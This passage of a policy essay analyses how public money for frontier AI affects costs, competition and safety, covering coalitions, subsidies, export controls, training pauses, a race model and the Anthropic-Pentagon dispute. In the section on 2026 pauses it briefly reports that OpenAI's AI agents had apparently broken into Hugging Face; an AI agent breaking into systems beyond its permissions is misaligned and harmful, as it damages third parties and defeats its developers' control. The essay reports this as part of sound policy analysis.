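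A public laboratory that only did research would need much less compute, because a large part of the $103 billion will go toward serving customers. But it would still have to pay its staff, and it would have no revenue from customers. The $12 billion figure is also out of date, because Anthropic's compute bill has since risen sharply.

China could also afford the annual bill of $103 billion, which would be about 0.5% of its output. Its main obstacle is American export controls on the chips it can buy, which it can't easily overcome by spending more. In the United States, private investors already fund several frontier developers, so the government would need a reason to take over other than a shortage of money.

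Middle-sized countries are in a very different position. Britain could afford $12 billion a year, which is about 0.3% of its output, but $103 billion would be about 2.5%, roughly what it spends on defence. For Switzerland, $103 billion would be about a tenth of output.

Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, estimates that a group of such countries would have to spend about $500 billion over four years to reach the frontier together. Of this, $275 billion to $300 billion would buy and install about three million modern Nvidia chips, six times the minimum planned for the EU's five gigafactories. Another $25 billion would buy out existing companies such as Mistral. Leicht warns that his numbers could be off by a lot, and he expects some readers to see them as a plan and others as proof that the idea is hopeless.

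The coalition members Leicht considers most likely are the EU, Canada and Australia. The bill of $125 billion a year would be about 0.5% of their combined output, slightly more than Apollo's share of US output at its peak. It would be more than half of the EU's annual budget, so national treasuries would have to provide most of it. Leicht thinks the coalition's venture markets could not fund a project this large, even together. The governments would own the resulting laboratory and could sell part of it later, but they would bear nearly all of the early loss if it failed.

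### Taxes, budgets and pay

A tax costs the economy more than it raises, because some people work less to avoid it and some companies cancel investments that would have been profitable without it. American guidance on public spending long put this extra cost at 25 cents per dollar of revenue. On that assumption, $12 billion of public compute costs the country $15 billion, and $103 billion costs about $129 billion. The laboratory would have to produce benefits worth at least that much, including benefits to people who never pay for its models.

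Belfield expects governments to borrow instead. If several countries share the project, each adds less to its own debt, and lenders might charge them less than they would charge one country taking a huge risk. Borrowing spreads the cost over many years, but taxpayers still pay the interest. At 4% interest, borrowing $103 billion a year for four years would add over $16 billion to annual interest payments.

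Budget rules may be a bigger problem than the amount of money needed. Congress decides most research spending one year at a time, while a frontier developer has to reserve compute years ahead. In 1993 Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas, after the government had spent about $2 billion and dug many miles of tunnel. If an AI laboratory were cancelled, the government could at least sell or reuse the chips, but they would have lost much of their value.

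Governments can commit money for longer, as the CHIPS Act did by providing five years of funding in one law. Leicht wants his coalition's members to irrevocably hand over most of their money, staff and computing access at the start, which would protect the project from elections and from American attempts to lure members away. Belfield's step-by-step plan instead lets members learn from each model before they pay for the next. A project can't fully combine the two approaches, because members who have bound themselves to keep paying can't stop in response to what they learn.

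Public pay scales also make it hard to hire the best researchers. Most American civil servants can't earn a basic salary above roughly $200,000, while Meta reportedly offered some AI researchers pay packages worth over $100 million in 2025. A government can avoid its pay scale by hiring a contractor to run the laboratory, as the United States does for most of its national laboratories, or by setting up a company. Leicht prefers a company whose leaders have as much freedom as those of a private developer. Voters might still object to a publicly funded researcher earning a hundred times as much as a minister.

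Abecassis and colleagues are more hopeful about recruitment. They point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or now work in, countries other than the United States and China. That number includes people who left for American companies long ago, so it measures how many researchers a multinational laboratory could try to recruit. How many would accept depends on the pay, colleagues and compute they were offered.

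### Imported chips

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody, as *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. Leicht considers this the strongest reason for other countries to build a frontier model of their own.

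But a European model would run on American technology too. Nvidia designs the chips in JUPITER, and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes them. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited sales of such chips to most of the world, including friendly countries such as Switzerland and Poland, but the Trump administration dropped it before companies had to comply. The American government could block a coalition's order for three million chips.

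Owning chips is still safer than renting access to a model, because chips already in use normally keep working even if the supplier's government changes its mind. But this advantage could disappear if chips had a built-in lock that slowed or stopped them unless an outside authority kept renewing its approval. Belfield suggests such a lock to discourage smuggling, but whoever controlled it could also put pressure on a lawful owner.

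Singh and Sengupta, who work at the consulting firm Accenture, conclude that countries should manage their dependence instead of trying to end it. In their mathematical model, a country's control over AI models depends partly on its data capacity multiplied by its compute capacity, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If data capacity is 0.2 and compute capacity is 0.5, raising compute to 0.9 increases the product from 0.10 to 0.18, while raising data to 0.5 increases it to 0.25. The equation is a useful warning against buying chips and neglecting everything else, but it leaves out what competitors spend, so it can't show whether a country could catch up with the leaders.

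Woodward and Rogoyski think most countries can control how they run AI, what data it uses and which rules it follows, but can't train frontier models at the leaders' pace. A public data centre that runs a good downloadable model would give a country much of this control at a small fraction of the cost. Abecassis and colleagues object that such models lag behind and that their supply could stop. For security reasons, governments may forbid developers to release the most capable ones.

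In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes tested Moonshot's downloadable Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company's network. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. A country that relied on Kimi K3 would have a capable system, but the gap could put it at a disadvantage in cyber defence. The same gap would matter much less for schools, hospitals and most offices.

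## Effects on competition

When a government helps one frontier developer, it changes how much the others have to spend to keep up. Whether this does any harm depends partly on how open the market was beforehand.

### The market without state money

Anton Korinek, an economist, and Jai Vipra, who studies technology policy, argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025) that the costs of frontier AI favour a few large developers. Training is a fixed cost, so it stays the same however many customers the model attracts. If a model lasts a year and costs $10 billion to train, plus $50 to serve each customer, a developer with 200 million customers spends an average of $100 per customer, while one with 100 million spends $150. If both charge $120, the larger developer makes a profit of $4 billion and the smaller one loses $3 billion.

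A general-purpose model also spreads the cost of training over many markets, because the same model can write software and answer customers' letters. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Vipra and Korinek concluded that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several. They expected much stronger competition among less capable models. By 2025 they described competition among the leaders as fierce, but still worried that the market could "tip", leaving one company too far ahead for anyone to catch.

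No company has yet come to dominate the frontier AI market. Anthropic earned very little in 2023, when OpenAI's ChatGPT was already famous, and has since overtaken OpenAI in revenue. But Anthropic entered when a frontier training run cost a small fraction of what it costs now, so its success is weak evidence that a company founded today could do the same.

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage market share and adding up the results. Four equal developers give a total of 2,500, well above the 1,800 at which American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated. If customers would accept models from 20 equal developers, the total would be 500. Measured concentration therefore depends on which models count as substitutes. A school that can use last year's model has many suppliers, while a software company that needs the best available one may have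 two or three. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the AI supply chain, warns that high concentration doesn't prove market power, because efficient companies may have won more customers.

### Dependence on cloud companies

Only a few companies can supply compute on the scale frontier developers need, and the largest of them also own shares in the developers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, ordered companies to provide internal documents for a study of three such partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. According to the FTC, the cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in total, and all three were also developing their own AI models.

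The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes how scarce chips went to the biggest customers. One cloud company complained internally that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share. In 2023 a cloud company wrote that it was "unable to serve a growing number of startups" that needed chips for short periods and couldn't commit to long contracts. New developers therefore had trouble getting compute at any price, while established ones got it cheaply.

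FTC staff also worried that a cloud company could learn about its partner's finances, customers and training methods, and use this knowledge to improve a competing model. Spending commitments and software written for one company's chips can make it expensive for the developer to switch providers. The staff did not accuse anyone of breaking the law, and noted that a proper competition analysis would need evidence from companies outside the partnerships. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported only part of the report. He became the agency's chairman three days later.

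The evidence ends in September 2024, and some of it is out of date. Anthropic now rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and several smaller suppliers, so a successful developer can avoid depending on a single cloud company. But its spending commitment to Amazon has grown from $4 billion over five years, agreed in 2023, to at least $110 billion by 2036. Compute is still scarce enough that Anthropic had to pay high prices for extra capacity this summer, and a new laboratory would face the same prices without Anthropic's revenue.

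### Support for established developers

In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton explained why some large markets have room for only a few companies. If companies can win customers by spending more on research or advertising, a bigger market may lead to more spending by existing companies rather than to more companies. A subsidy for established AI developers can have the same effect.

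Suppose AI developers together earn $60 billion a year from customers, after the cost of serving them, and split it equally. If a competitive model costs $10 billion to train, six developers can break even. The government then gives $5 billion to each of three established developers, which spend it on better models, raising the cost of a competitive model to $15 billion. The subsidized developers still break even, but the other three lose $5 billion each. Two of those three have to leave before the remaining one can cover its costs.

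Customers get better models in this example, at least at first. If the three developers had paid the money out to their shareholders instead, it would have been no harder for new companies to enter the market, but taxpayers would have got nothing for their $15 billion.

Loan guarantees and tax relief can have similar effects when only established companies can use them. In the earlier example of a $10 billion loan, an entrant without a public guarantee would pay $400 million more in interest each year than a competitor that had one. The government can reduce this effect by offering the same terms to any developer that meets published conditions, but a condition such as five years of revenue would exclude most new developers.

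### When the owner is also the regulator

The US Commerce Department owns shares in Intel, decides who may export advanced chips, and told Anthropic in June 2026 that it needed a licence to serve foreign users. Its officials can therefore make decisions that benefit the government's shareholding but harm competition.

If the government owned 5% of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, a licensing decision that moved $100 billion of market value from Anthropic to OpenAI would raise the value of the government's stake by $5 billion. Giving up its voting rights would not remove this incentive to favor OpenAI, because the gain comes from the share price.

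Equal stakes in every developer would remove the government's reason to prefer one, but would give it an interest in the whole industry's profits. Price cuts that helped customers would then cost the government money. A 2018 study by José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated that shareholders with stakes in competing airlines had raised U.S. fares by 3% to 7%, although other economists dispute the result. The same concern applies to Sam Altman's proposal for a 5% stake in each leading company and, more strongly, to the Sanders bill, which would give one public fund half of every large AI company.

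The US government's share of Nvidia's Chinese sales creates a conflict of interest even without the government owning shares in the company. In August 2025 Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China in return for export licences. That December President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, a more powerful chip, there in return for a 25% share of sales. On $10 billion of sales, the government would receive $2.5 billion, which it would lose if it refused the licence on security grounds.

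Critics object that paying the government for permission to sell chips to China doesn't make a dangerous sale safer. Supporters reply that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That may be true, but it is a reason to allow the sales, not to charge for them. The chips also help Chinese developers compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, and when supply is short, each chip sold to China is one that an American developer can't buy.

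The payments also raise a legal problem. The US Constitution bans taxes on exports, and a 2018 law bans fees for export licence applications. In January 2026 the administration introduced a 25% tariff on chips that enter the United States on their way to buyers abroad, which lets it collect the money as an import tax.

It is harder to tell whether officials have favoured the companies they own. Scott Lincicome's examples of pressure on Intel's potential customers are worrying, but they rest on press reports about private conversations. Comparing licence decisions for companies inside and outside the government's portfolio would provide better evidence, but outsiders can't do this because American law keeps most licence applications confidential.

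Governments can reduce the conflict between investing in companies and regulating them by giving the two roles to separate bodies. Norway's finance ministry sets the rules for the country's sovereign wealth fund and the central bank manages the investments, but neither licenses chip exports. A similar American fund could hold the government's Intel shares, though a president who controlled both the fund and the regulator could still coordinate them.

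### Support for entrants

Public money can also make entry easier. A laboratory that receives free compute can test its ideas without signing a long cloud contract, which the start-ups in the FTC's documents could not do. Most public computing programmes are too small to get an entrant to the frontier, but they can help it produce results that private investors can judge.

A government can require developers that take public money to release their models for anyone to download. If a base model costs $100 million to train and $2 million to adapt for medical use, one public model could save each of ten medical companies most of that $100 million. The companies could then compete on how well they adapt the model.

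A developer that is required to give its model away will find it harder to earn back its share of the training bill, so private investors will put in less and the government will have to pay more. Foreign competitors can also download the model. The requirement adds little if developers would have released their models anyway, as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Xiaomi have done for commercial reasons. Free models also help companies that build on AI more than they help anyone who wants to train a better frontier model.

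Governments can lower some barriers without a subsidy. From January 2027, the EU's Data Act bans cloud companies from charging customers for switching providers. This addresses one of the costs that worried the FTC's staff, but it doesn't release customers from commitments to spend a minimum amount.

### What Chinese factories can teach

Aghion, Cai and colleagues (2015), in *Industrial Policy and Competition*, tested whether subsidies work better when companies have to compete. Their theory is that companies may prefer to make different products to avoid competing with each other. A subsidy that draws several of them into the same promising industry can increase the pressure on each to innovate.

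The researchers used data on China's medium and large industrial companies from 1998 to 2007, including the subsidies, tax holidays and cheap loans they received and the tariffs that protected them. They measured competition by profit margins, assuming that companies with strong competitors can't keep large profits. Support raised productivity growth when it went to industries that were already competitive. It also worked better when the government spread it across many companies in an industry or directed it to younger and more productive ones. An earlier version of the paper, by Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues (2011), also found better results when aid was not concentrated in one or a few companies.

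This is a good argument against choosing a single national developer, but it is hard to apply in detail to frontier AI. Most industries in the Chinese data had many companies, and a factory could benefit from a modest subsidy. If a government divided $10 billion equally among 100 AI developers, each would get $100 million, too little to train a current frontier model. Many of the Chinese companies were also adopting technology that already existed elsewhere, whereas frontier developers have to discover what works.

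Profit margins are a confusing measure of competition in AI. Anthropic's high margin on serving customers looks like a monopolist's, but its operating loss after research and other costs looks like that of a company facing extreme competition. Aghion and his colleagues used a measure closer to operating profit, which works well for a factory but less well for a company that spends heavily now on products it will sell later.

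The study therefore offers more guidance on funding that many companies can use, such as grants for new training methods or AI applications. A government can spread this funding widely and still give each company enough.

### American champions and European state aid

The Trump administration's plan to name more than two dozen "national champions" mostly offers help with selling abroad. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen AI* lists faster export licences, government support overseas and access to federal financing. The day after the Wall Street Journal reported the plan, the Commerce Department selected 33 groups of companies for its AI export programme. That selection may well be what the Journal had heard about, but *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) still described the naming of champions as a separate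 future event.

Each group offers foreign buyers a complete package of hardware, data systems, models, security and software applications. The Commerce Department received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The 33 groups have 19 lead companies, because several companies lead more than one group, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*.

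Selection for the American AI Exports Program carries no subsidy. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) lets applicants say whether they want loans, guarantees or equity investments, but does not commit the government to providing any. Confusingly, the rules use "National Champion Enterprise" only for a foreign company that supplies the main hardware or the models in a package for its own country.

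The programme sets no limit on the number of groups, and a company can join several. But a group must cover all five parts of the package, and its lead company needs international experience, which favours large firms. A second route, due to open on 30 November, will let companies apply for a single deal with only the parts the buyer wants, which should suit smaller developers better.

Faster licences for selected groups can still hurt companies outside the programme. Suppose officials can process 100 applications a month and 300 are already waiting, so a new applicant waits three months. If 60 applications from selected groups now go to the front of the queue each month, officials can process only 40 others, and the wait for everyone else grows to seven and a half months. The government has spent nothing, but a small company could lose its first foreign customer because of the delay.

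The European Union's treaties, by contrast, generally forbid a member state to favour particular companies in ways that distort competition and affect trade between members, unless the European Commission approves. The Commission asks whether the aid solves a problem that the market wouldn't, whether it changes what the company does, and whether a smaller sum would be enough. It can order a government to recover illegal aid with interest. In 2024 the EU's highest court confirmed that Ireland had to collect €13 billion from Apple for tax advantages the Commission had ruled illegal.

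An EU member state can avoid state aid rules by investing on terms that a private investor would accept. A public bank that joins a funding round at the same price and risk as private venture firms normally gives no aid. This test protects competitors from hidden subsidies, but it also makes it hard for a government to fund a developer that private investors have turned down.

EU state aid rules don't cover money that the EU itself controls and spends, and the Commission relaxes them in emergencies. Germany accounted for 53% of the crisis aid the Commission approved in 2022, and France for 24%. If Europe treated AI as a similar emergency, the countries with the largest budgets could help their own developers most, and a start-up in Portugal might have to compete with a subsidised German one.

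### The case for champions

Supporters of national champions think size is an advantage in AI. Today Headline's *US-China race takes center stage as Trump defines AI policy* reports that the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 claimed the country with the largest AI industry would set global standards and gain economic and military advantages. David Sacks told reporters that the aim was "to win the AI race", according to CBS News' *White House unveils U.S. strategic plan on AI. Here's what it includes*. A foreign government that builds its services on American chips and models may find it expensive to switch later, so on this view the US would gain a lasting advantage over China by supplying them first.

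Security is the other main argument. Owen Tedford of Beacon Policy Advisors warned in the Today Headline article that a country that relies on others for technology may lose access to it in a crisis. Other governments can make the same argument about relying on the United States, especially since Anthropic switched off its best models in June 2026.

The argument from size is fairly persuasive for a middle-sized country, where several developers might each be too small to train a frontier model. It is weaker in the United States, where private investors have already made several developers very large. China doesn't clearly support the case for champions either, because DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Xiaomi compete hard with one another. A government with several suppliers is also more secure than one with a single champion, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed.

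European governments backed national champions in computing in the 1960s, when IBM dominated the market. Britain supported ICL and France supported CII, partly by buying their computers. CII merged with a company linked to the American firm Honeywell in 1976, and Japan's Fujitsu bought 80% of ICL in 1990. Both companies might have failed sooner without public support, but it didn't make them as competitive as IBM.

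In 2019 the European Commission blocked a merger between the train makers Siemens and Alstom. The French and German governments had wanted a European champion to compete with China's state-owned CRRC. The Commission expected the merger to raise prices for European railways and thought CRRC was unlikely to enter their market soon. Chinese competition in AI is already here, since anyone can download Kimi K3, so the threat is more real than it was for trains. That competition also limits what a champion could charge, but a merger would remove some of the pressure to improve.

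The American list is less risky for competition than backing a single champion because it reportedly includes direct competitors such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It would do more harm if companies had to be on it to get government contracts or loans, since a company founded next year would be ineligible.

### Subsidy races

Governments also compete with each other. Suppose an AI company will build a laboratory in one of two similar countries, and the laboratory is worth $6 billion to the country that gets it. The table shows each country's expected gain after paying any subsidy, if the company takes the better offer and tosses a coin when the offers are equal.

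| | Country B offers nothing | Country B offers $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A offers nothing** | A: $3 billion; B: $3 billion | A: nothing; B: $4 billion |
| **Country A offers $2 billion** | A: $4 billion; B: nothing | A: $2 billion; B: $2 billion |

Each country does better by offering the subsidy, whatever the other does. Both therefore offer it, and each expects $2 billion instead of the $3 billion it would expect if neither did. If they keep raising their bids, the subsidy can approach $6 billion, and the company gets nearly all the benefit.

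Subsidies can influence where a company wants to build, but they can't give it enough customers. Germany raised its offer for an Intel chip factory in Magdeburg from €6.8 billion to almost €10 billion in 2023, after the United States passed the CHIPS Act. Intel cancelled the factory in 2025. The EU had also begun to let its members match foreign subsidies for some clean technologies. Germany used this rule to offer the Swedish battery maker Northvolt €902 million to build a factory in Germany instead of the United States, but Northvolt went bankrupt in 2025 before finishing it.

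Agreements to stop a subsidy race are difficult to enforce. The United States and the EU argued for 17 years at the World Trade Organization about support for Boeing and Airbus, and both won the right to impose tariffs before they suspended the dispute in 2021. Cheap electricity, free compute and government orders for AI would be harder to count than aircraft subsidies, which are relatively visible.

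Competition between governments to subsidize AI isn't always wasteful. If companies spend too little on research because much of the benefit goes to others, competing subsidies can bring spending closer to the right level. This may be true for AI safety research or for models in languages with few speakers. It is less likely to be true for frontier training, which private investors already fund heavily.

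### Duplicated national models

Many countries are paying for their own models, and some of this work overlaps. If ten countries each spend $1 billion on a general-purpose model, they may get ten similar models that are all behind the frontier. The same $10 billion could pay for one much larger model that they all share, as in the proposal for an Airbus for AI.

Several attempts can be better than one when nobody knows which method will work. If each of ten teams has a 20% chance of finding a much better way to train models, and their chances are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one succeeds. The benefit largely disappears if all ten follow the same published method, because they will probably succeed or fail together. Separate models also give users an alternative if one supplier raises its price or withdraws.

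Governments could keep much of this variety at a lower cost by sharing data, software and test results, and by training a large model together only after smaller experiments had shown which method was best. They would have to agree on where to build the computers and whose companies could sell the result, which are the same questions that lead countries to start national projects.

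## Effects on safety

Careful development mainly requires time. If tests suggest that a new model might deceive its users or help someone build a weapon, its developer may have to stop training for weeks or months while researchers look for the cause. How long the developer can wait depends partly on who is paying for the model and what they want from it.

### What a training pause costs

Anthropic's five largest compute deals would cost about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver all the capacity. About 80% of its commitments either can't be cancelled or must be paid whether or not it uses the capacity. Applying that share to the annual cost gives an estimate of roughly $7 billion owed for each month of a training pause.

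The $103 billion and the 80% come from different disclosures. Tom's Hardware estimated the $103 billion from the October filing, mostly by spreading each deal evenly over its term. CNA reported the 80%, which is based on the earlier confidential draft and its $518 billion total. The $7 billion is probably too high, because SpaceXAI's contract accounts for about $37 billion of the $103 billion, and either side can end it on 90 days' notice from early 2027. The other four deals come to $5.5 billion a month. The payments EconoTimes reports for the year to September 2027 come from a single disclosure and average $5.9 billion a month.

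Anthropic owes this money whether it trains or not, so a pause wouldn't increase what it owes. The company would lose the progress it could have made with the chips, but it could keep serving customers, which took at most 27% of its compute in the first half of 2026. Anthropic says demand has consistently exceeded its compute, so during a short pause it could use some of the idle chips to serve more customers and rent less capacity at short notice. A pause of a month or two might cost it very little.

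A long pause would be much more expensive, because many customers would leave if competitors' models became clearly better. If Anthropic's monthly revenue fell to $2.8 billion, half its third-quarter level, while its monthly compute payments reached $8.6 billion and its other costs were $2 billion, it would lose $7.8 billion a month. At that rate, the $249 billion it had after its listing would last about 32 months. OpenAI is less able to afford a pause, since the $15 billion it raised this autumn would cover about four months of its recent losses even without one.

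A stock market listing also adds pressure. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* warned that analysts might call Anthropic slow and too safe if OpenAI released a more powerful product first. Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the votes, so disappointed shareholders can't remove them. But if the share price fell, Anthropic would have to sell more shares to raise the same amount, and its staff's shares would be worth less.

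A $20 billion cluster that loses a quarter of its value in a year loses about $400 million for each month it sits idle, whoever owns it. A government can absorb that loss without persuading new investors, but its officials may still be in a hurry. In January 1986, NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger although engineers had warned that cold weather could weaken the seals in its rockets, and seven astronauts died. NASA had no shareholders, but the official inquiry found that an overambitious flight schedule had put pressure on its managers.

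### The pauses of 2026

Private finance didn't stop developers from pausing training this year. After OpenAI found in July that its AI agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by trial and reward, until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in late September, and Reuters reported that it had shelved a model planned for release in October.

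OpenAI made these pauses during its difficult autumn funding round. They may have made the round harder by leaving OpenAI with less to sell, but AI shares were also falling at the time.

These pauses were short or covered only part of the developers' work, and they followed incidents that were already public or soon would be. They are weak evidence about whether a developer would stop for a year over a danger only its own staff had noticed.

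Dario Amodei's September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, quoted in Andrew Moran's report on Anthropic's listing, argues that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over training and release. According to Hindustan Times, he wrote, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure."

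Anthropic's prospectus is more guarded. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. The company also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. Anthropic can afford to keep Amodei's promise for a good while, but it hasn't yet had to choose between a long delay and losing its customers to a competitor.

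### Conditions on public money

A government could pay for a developer's compute on condition that the developer protects its models from theft, lets outsiders test them, and delays a release when a test goes badly. Private investors rarely ask for all three.

The CHIPS Act shows that American grants can carry demanding conditions. For ten years, companies that accepted the money couldn't significantly expand advanced chip production in China and a few other countries, and the Commerce Department could reclaim the whole grant if they did. Companies that asked for more than $150 million also had to explain how they would provide childcare for their workers. But the department dropped many of Intel's conditions when it took shares in the company, so conditions like these protect the public only as long as officials care about keeping them.

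The closest American equivalent for frontier AI was President Biden's January 2025 order that agencies lease federal land for AI data centres. Developers that used the sites would have had to follow security guidelines and assess the national security risks of the models they built there. President Trump revoked the order that July.

Government contracts carry some security conditions. A Pentagon agency spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before clearing it for top-secret work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Such vetting is meant to protect the government's secrets and may also make a company harder to steal from, but it doesn't test whether a model is dangerous. Other conditions have little to do with safety. In 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet his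 administration's standard of political neutrality, and South Korea's six-monthly tests have mostly compared performance and independence from foreign models. It is hard to find a large AI funding programme that withholds money until outsiders have tested a model for dangerous abilities.

A safety condition on government funding would work only if developers lost more by giving up the money than by complying. Suppose a government offers $500 million of compute to any developer that waits two months for outside tests. A start-up that would lose $200 million by waiting would accept, but an established developer that would lose $3 billion would turn down the compute and release its model without waiting. The offer would therefore most influence small laboratories, whose models are usually the least dangerous. A law that requires the same tests of every developer avoids this problem and costs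 taxpayers much less.

Governments can also pay for safety research directly. In July 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside researchers. Anthropic spent about that much on compute every ten hours in the first half of 2026, so governments could spend more on safety research and still spend far less than a frontier model costs.

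### How state money could speed a race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), built a simple mathematical model of teams competing to create the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

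Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and if e is 1, they consider a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows that the leader is 0.2 ahead, and e is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, its rival can win by choosing just under 0.4. Winning is then worth almost 0.4 to the rival and losing is worth 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5), so the rival does this and wins. If the leader chooses 0.4 instead, the rival would have to go below 0.2 to win. Winning would then be worth less than 0.2 and losing is worth 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5), so the rival has no reason to try. The highest safety level at which the leader still wins is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. In this example it is 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

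The model doesn't include public money, but the table shows what happens if a government changes the lead or the enmity.

| What the government does | Lead | Enmity | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 0.5 | 60% |
| Helps the rival close half the gap | 0.1 | 0.5 | 80% |
| Helps the leader double its lead | 0.4 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Makes the race a contest between hostile countries | 0.2 | 1 | 80% |

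A subsidy can therefore make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on who gets it. Funding a distant follower makes no difference as long as the follower stays at least 0.5 behind, because the leader can take full safety precautions and still win. By this reasoning, Switzerland's modest public model did no harm, but a huge programme that brought a third country almost level with the United States and China could be very harmful.

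The number of teams also affects safety. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), again up to 1, where n is the number of teams and μ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible capability. With μ at 1 and e at 0.5, two teams choose full safety, but four teams choose 0.5 and accept a 50% chance of disaster. Armstrong and his colleagues were surprised to find that teams generally take more risk when they know more about one another's capabilities.

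These percentages are not forecasts, because the model has one race and one winner, while real developers release new models every few months and learn from their mistakes. It also leaves out regulators, agreements between teams, and customers who avoid unreliable products. OpenAI stopped some of its training during fierce competition, which suggests that developers don't always cut safety as far as the model predicts. The model is more useful as a warning that a government can increase the danger just by treating AI as a contest its country must not lose.

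### When the state profits from a release

If the US government owned 5% of OpenAI, a delay that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost taxpayers about $6 billion. Critics of public ownership worry that regulators would then be reluctant to order a delay.

A government also has reasons for caution that a company lacks. Suppose a government owns 5% of a developer worth $1 trillion. An early release would add $20 billion to the developer's value, but carries a 1% chance of an accident that does $5 trillion of damage and bankrupts the company. The shareholders can lose only the value of their shares, so their expected loss is $10 billion and they favour the release. The government would gain $1 billion on its stake, but the expected damage to the country is $50 billion, so it should refuse. In practice, officials may care more about the gain, which could arrive before the next election,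 than about an accident that will probably never happen.

Experience with other industries supports the critics. In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared public and private facilities covered by US clean air and safe drinking water laws. The public ones broke the rules more often, and regulators were less likely to penalise them. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the two jobs to separate bodies, largely because its critics thought it had been too lenient.

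Public money can weaken regulation even when the government owns no shares. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered too burdensome. By contrast, the Sanders bill would use public shares to slow AI down. The effect of a government stake depends heavily on who votes the shares and whether the regulator answers to the same people.

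### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon signed its agreement with Anthropic in July 2025. The terms allowed some uses forbidden to ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic relied on the contract to enforce these two limits. According to the California court, Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude or block a forbidden use.

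In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such warfare and that surveillance laws hadn't anticipated what AI could do with information about Americans.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The court later noted that the threats were contradictory, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

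Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. The Pentagon then made formal designations under two laws. Anthropic challenged one in California and the other in Washington, D.C.

Judge Rita Lin in California sided with Anthropic on 26 March, but in April the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* quotes the appeals court describing the harm to Anthropic as "relatively contained". In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it, had given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused the law. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

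The Washington court ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the law in the California case covers an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. The majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motives. It also thought the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements.

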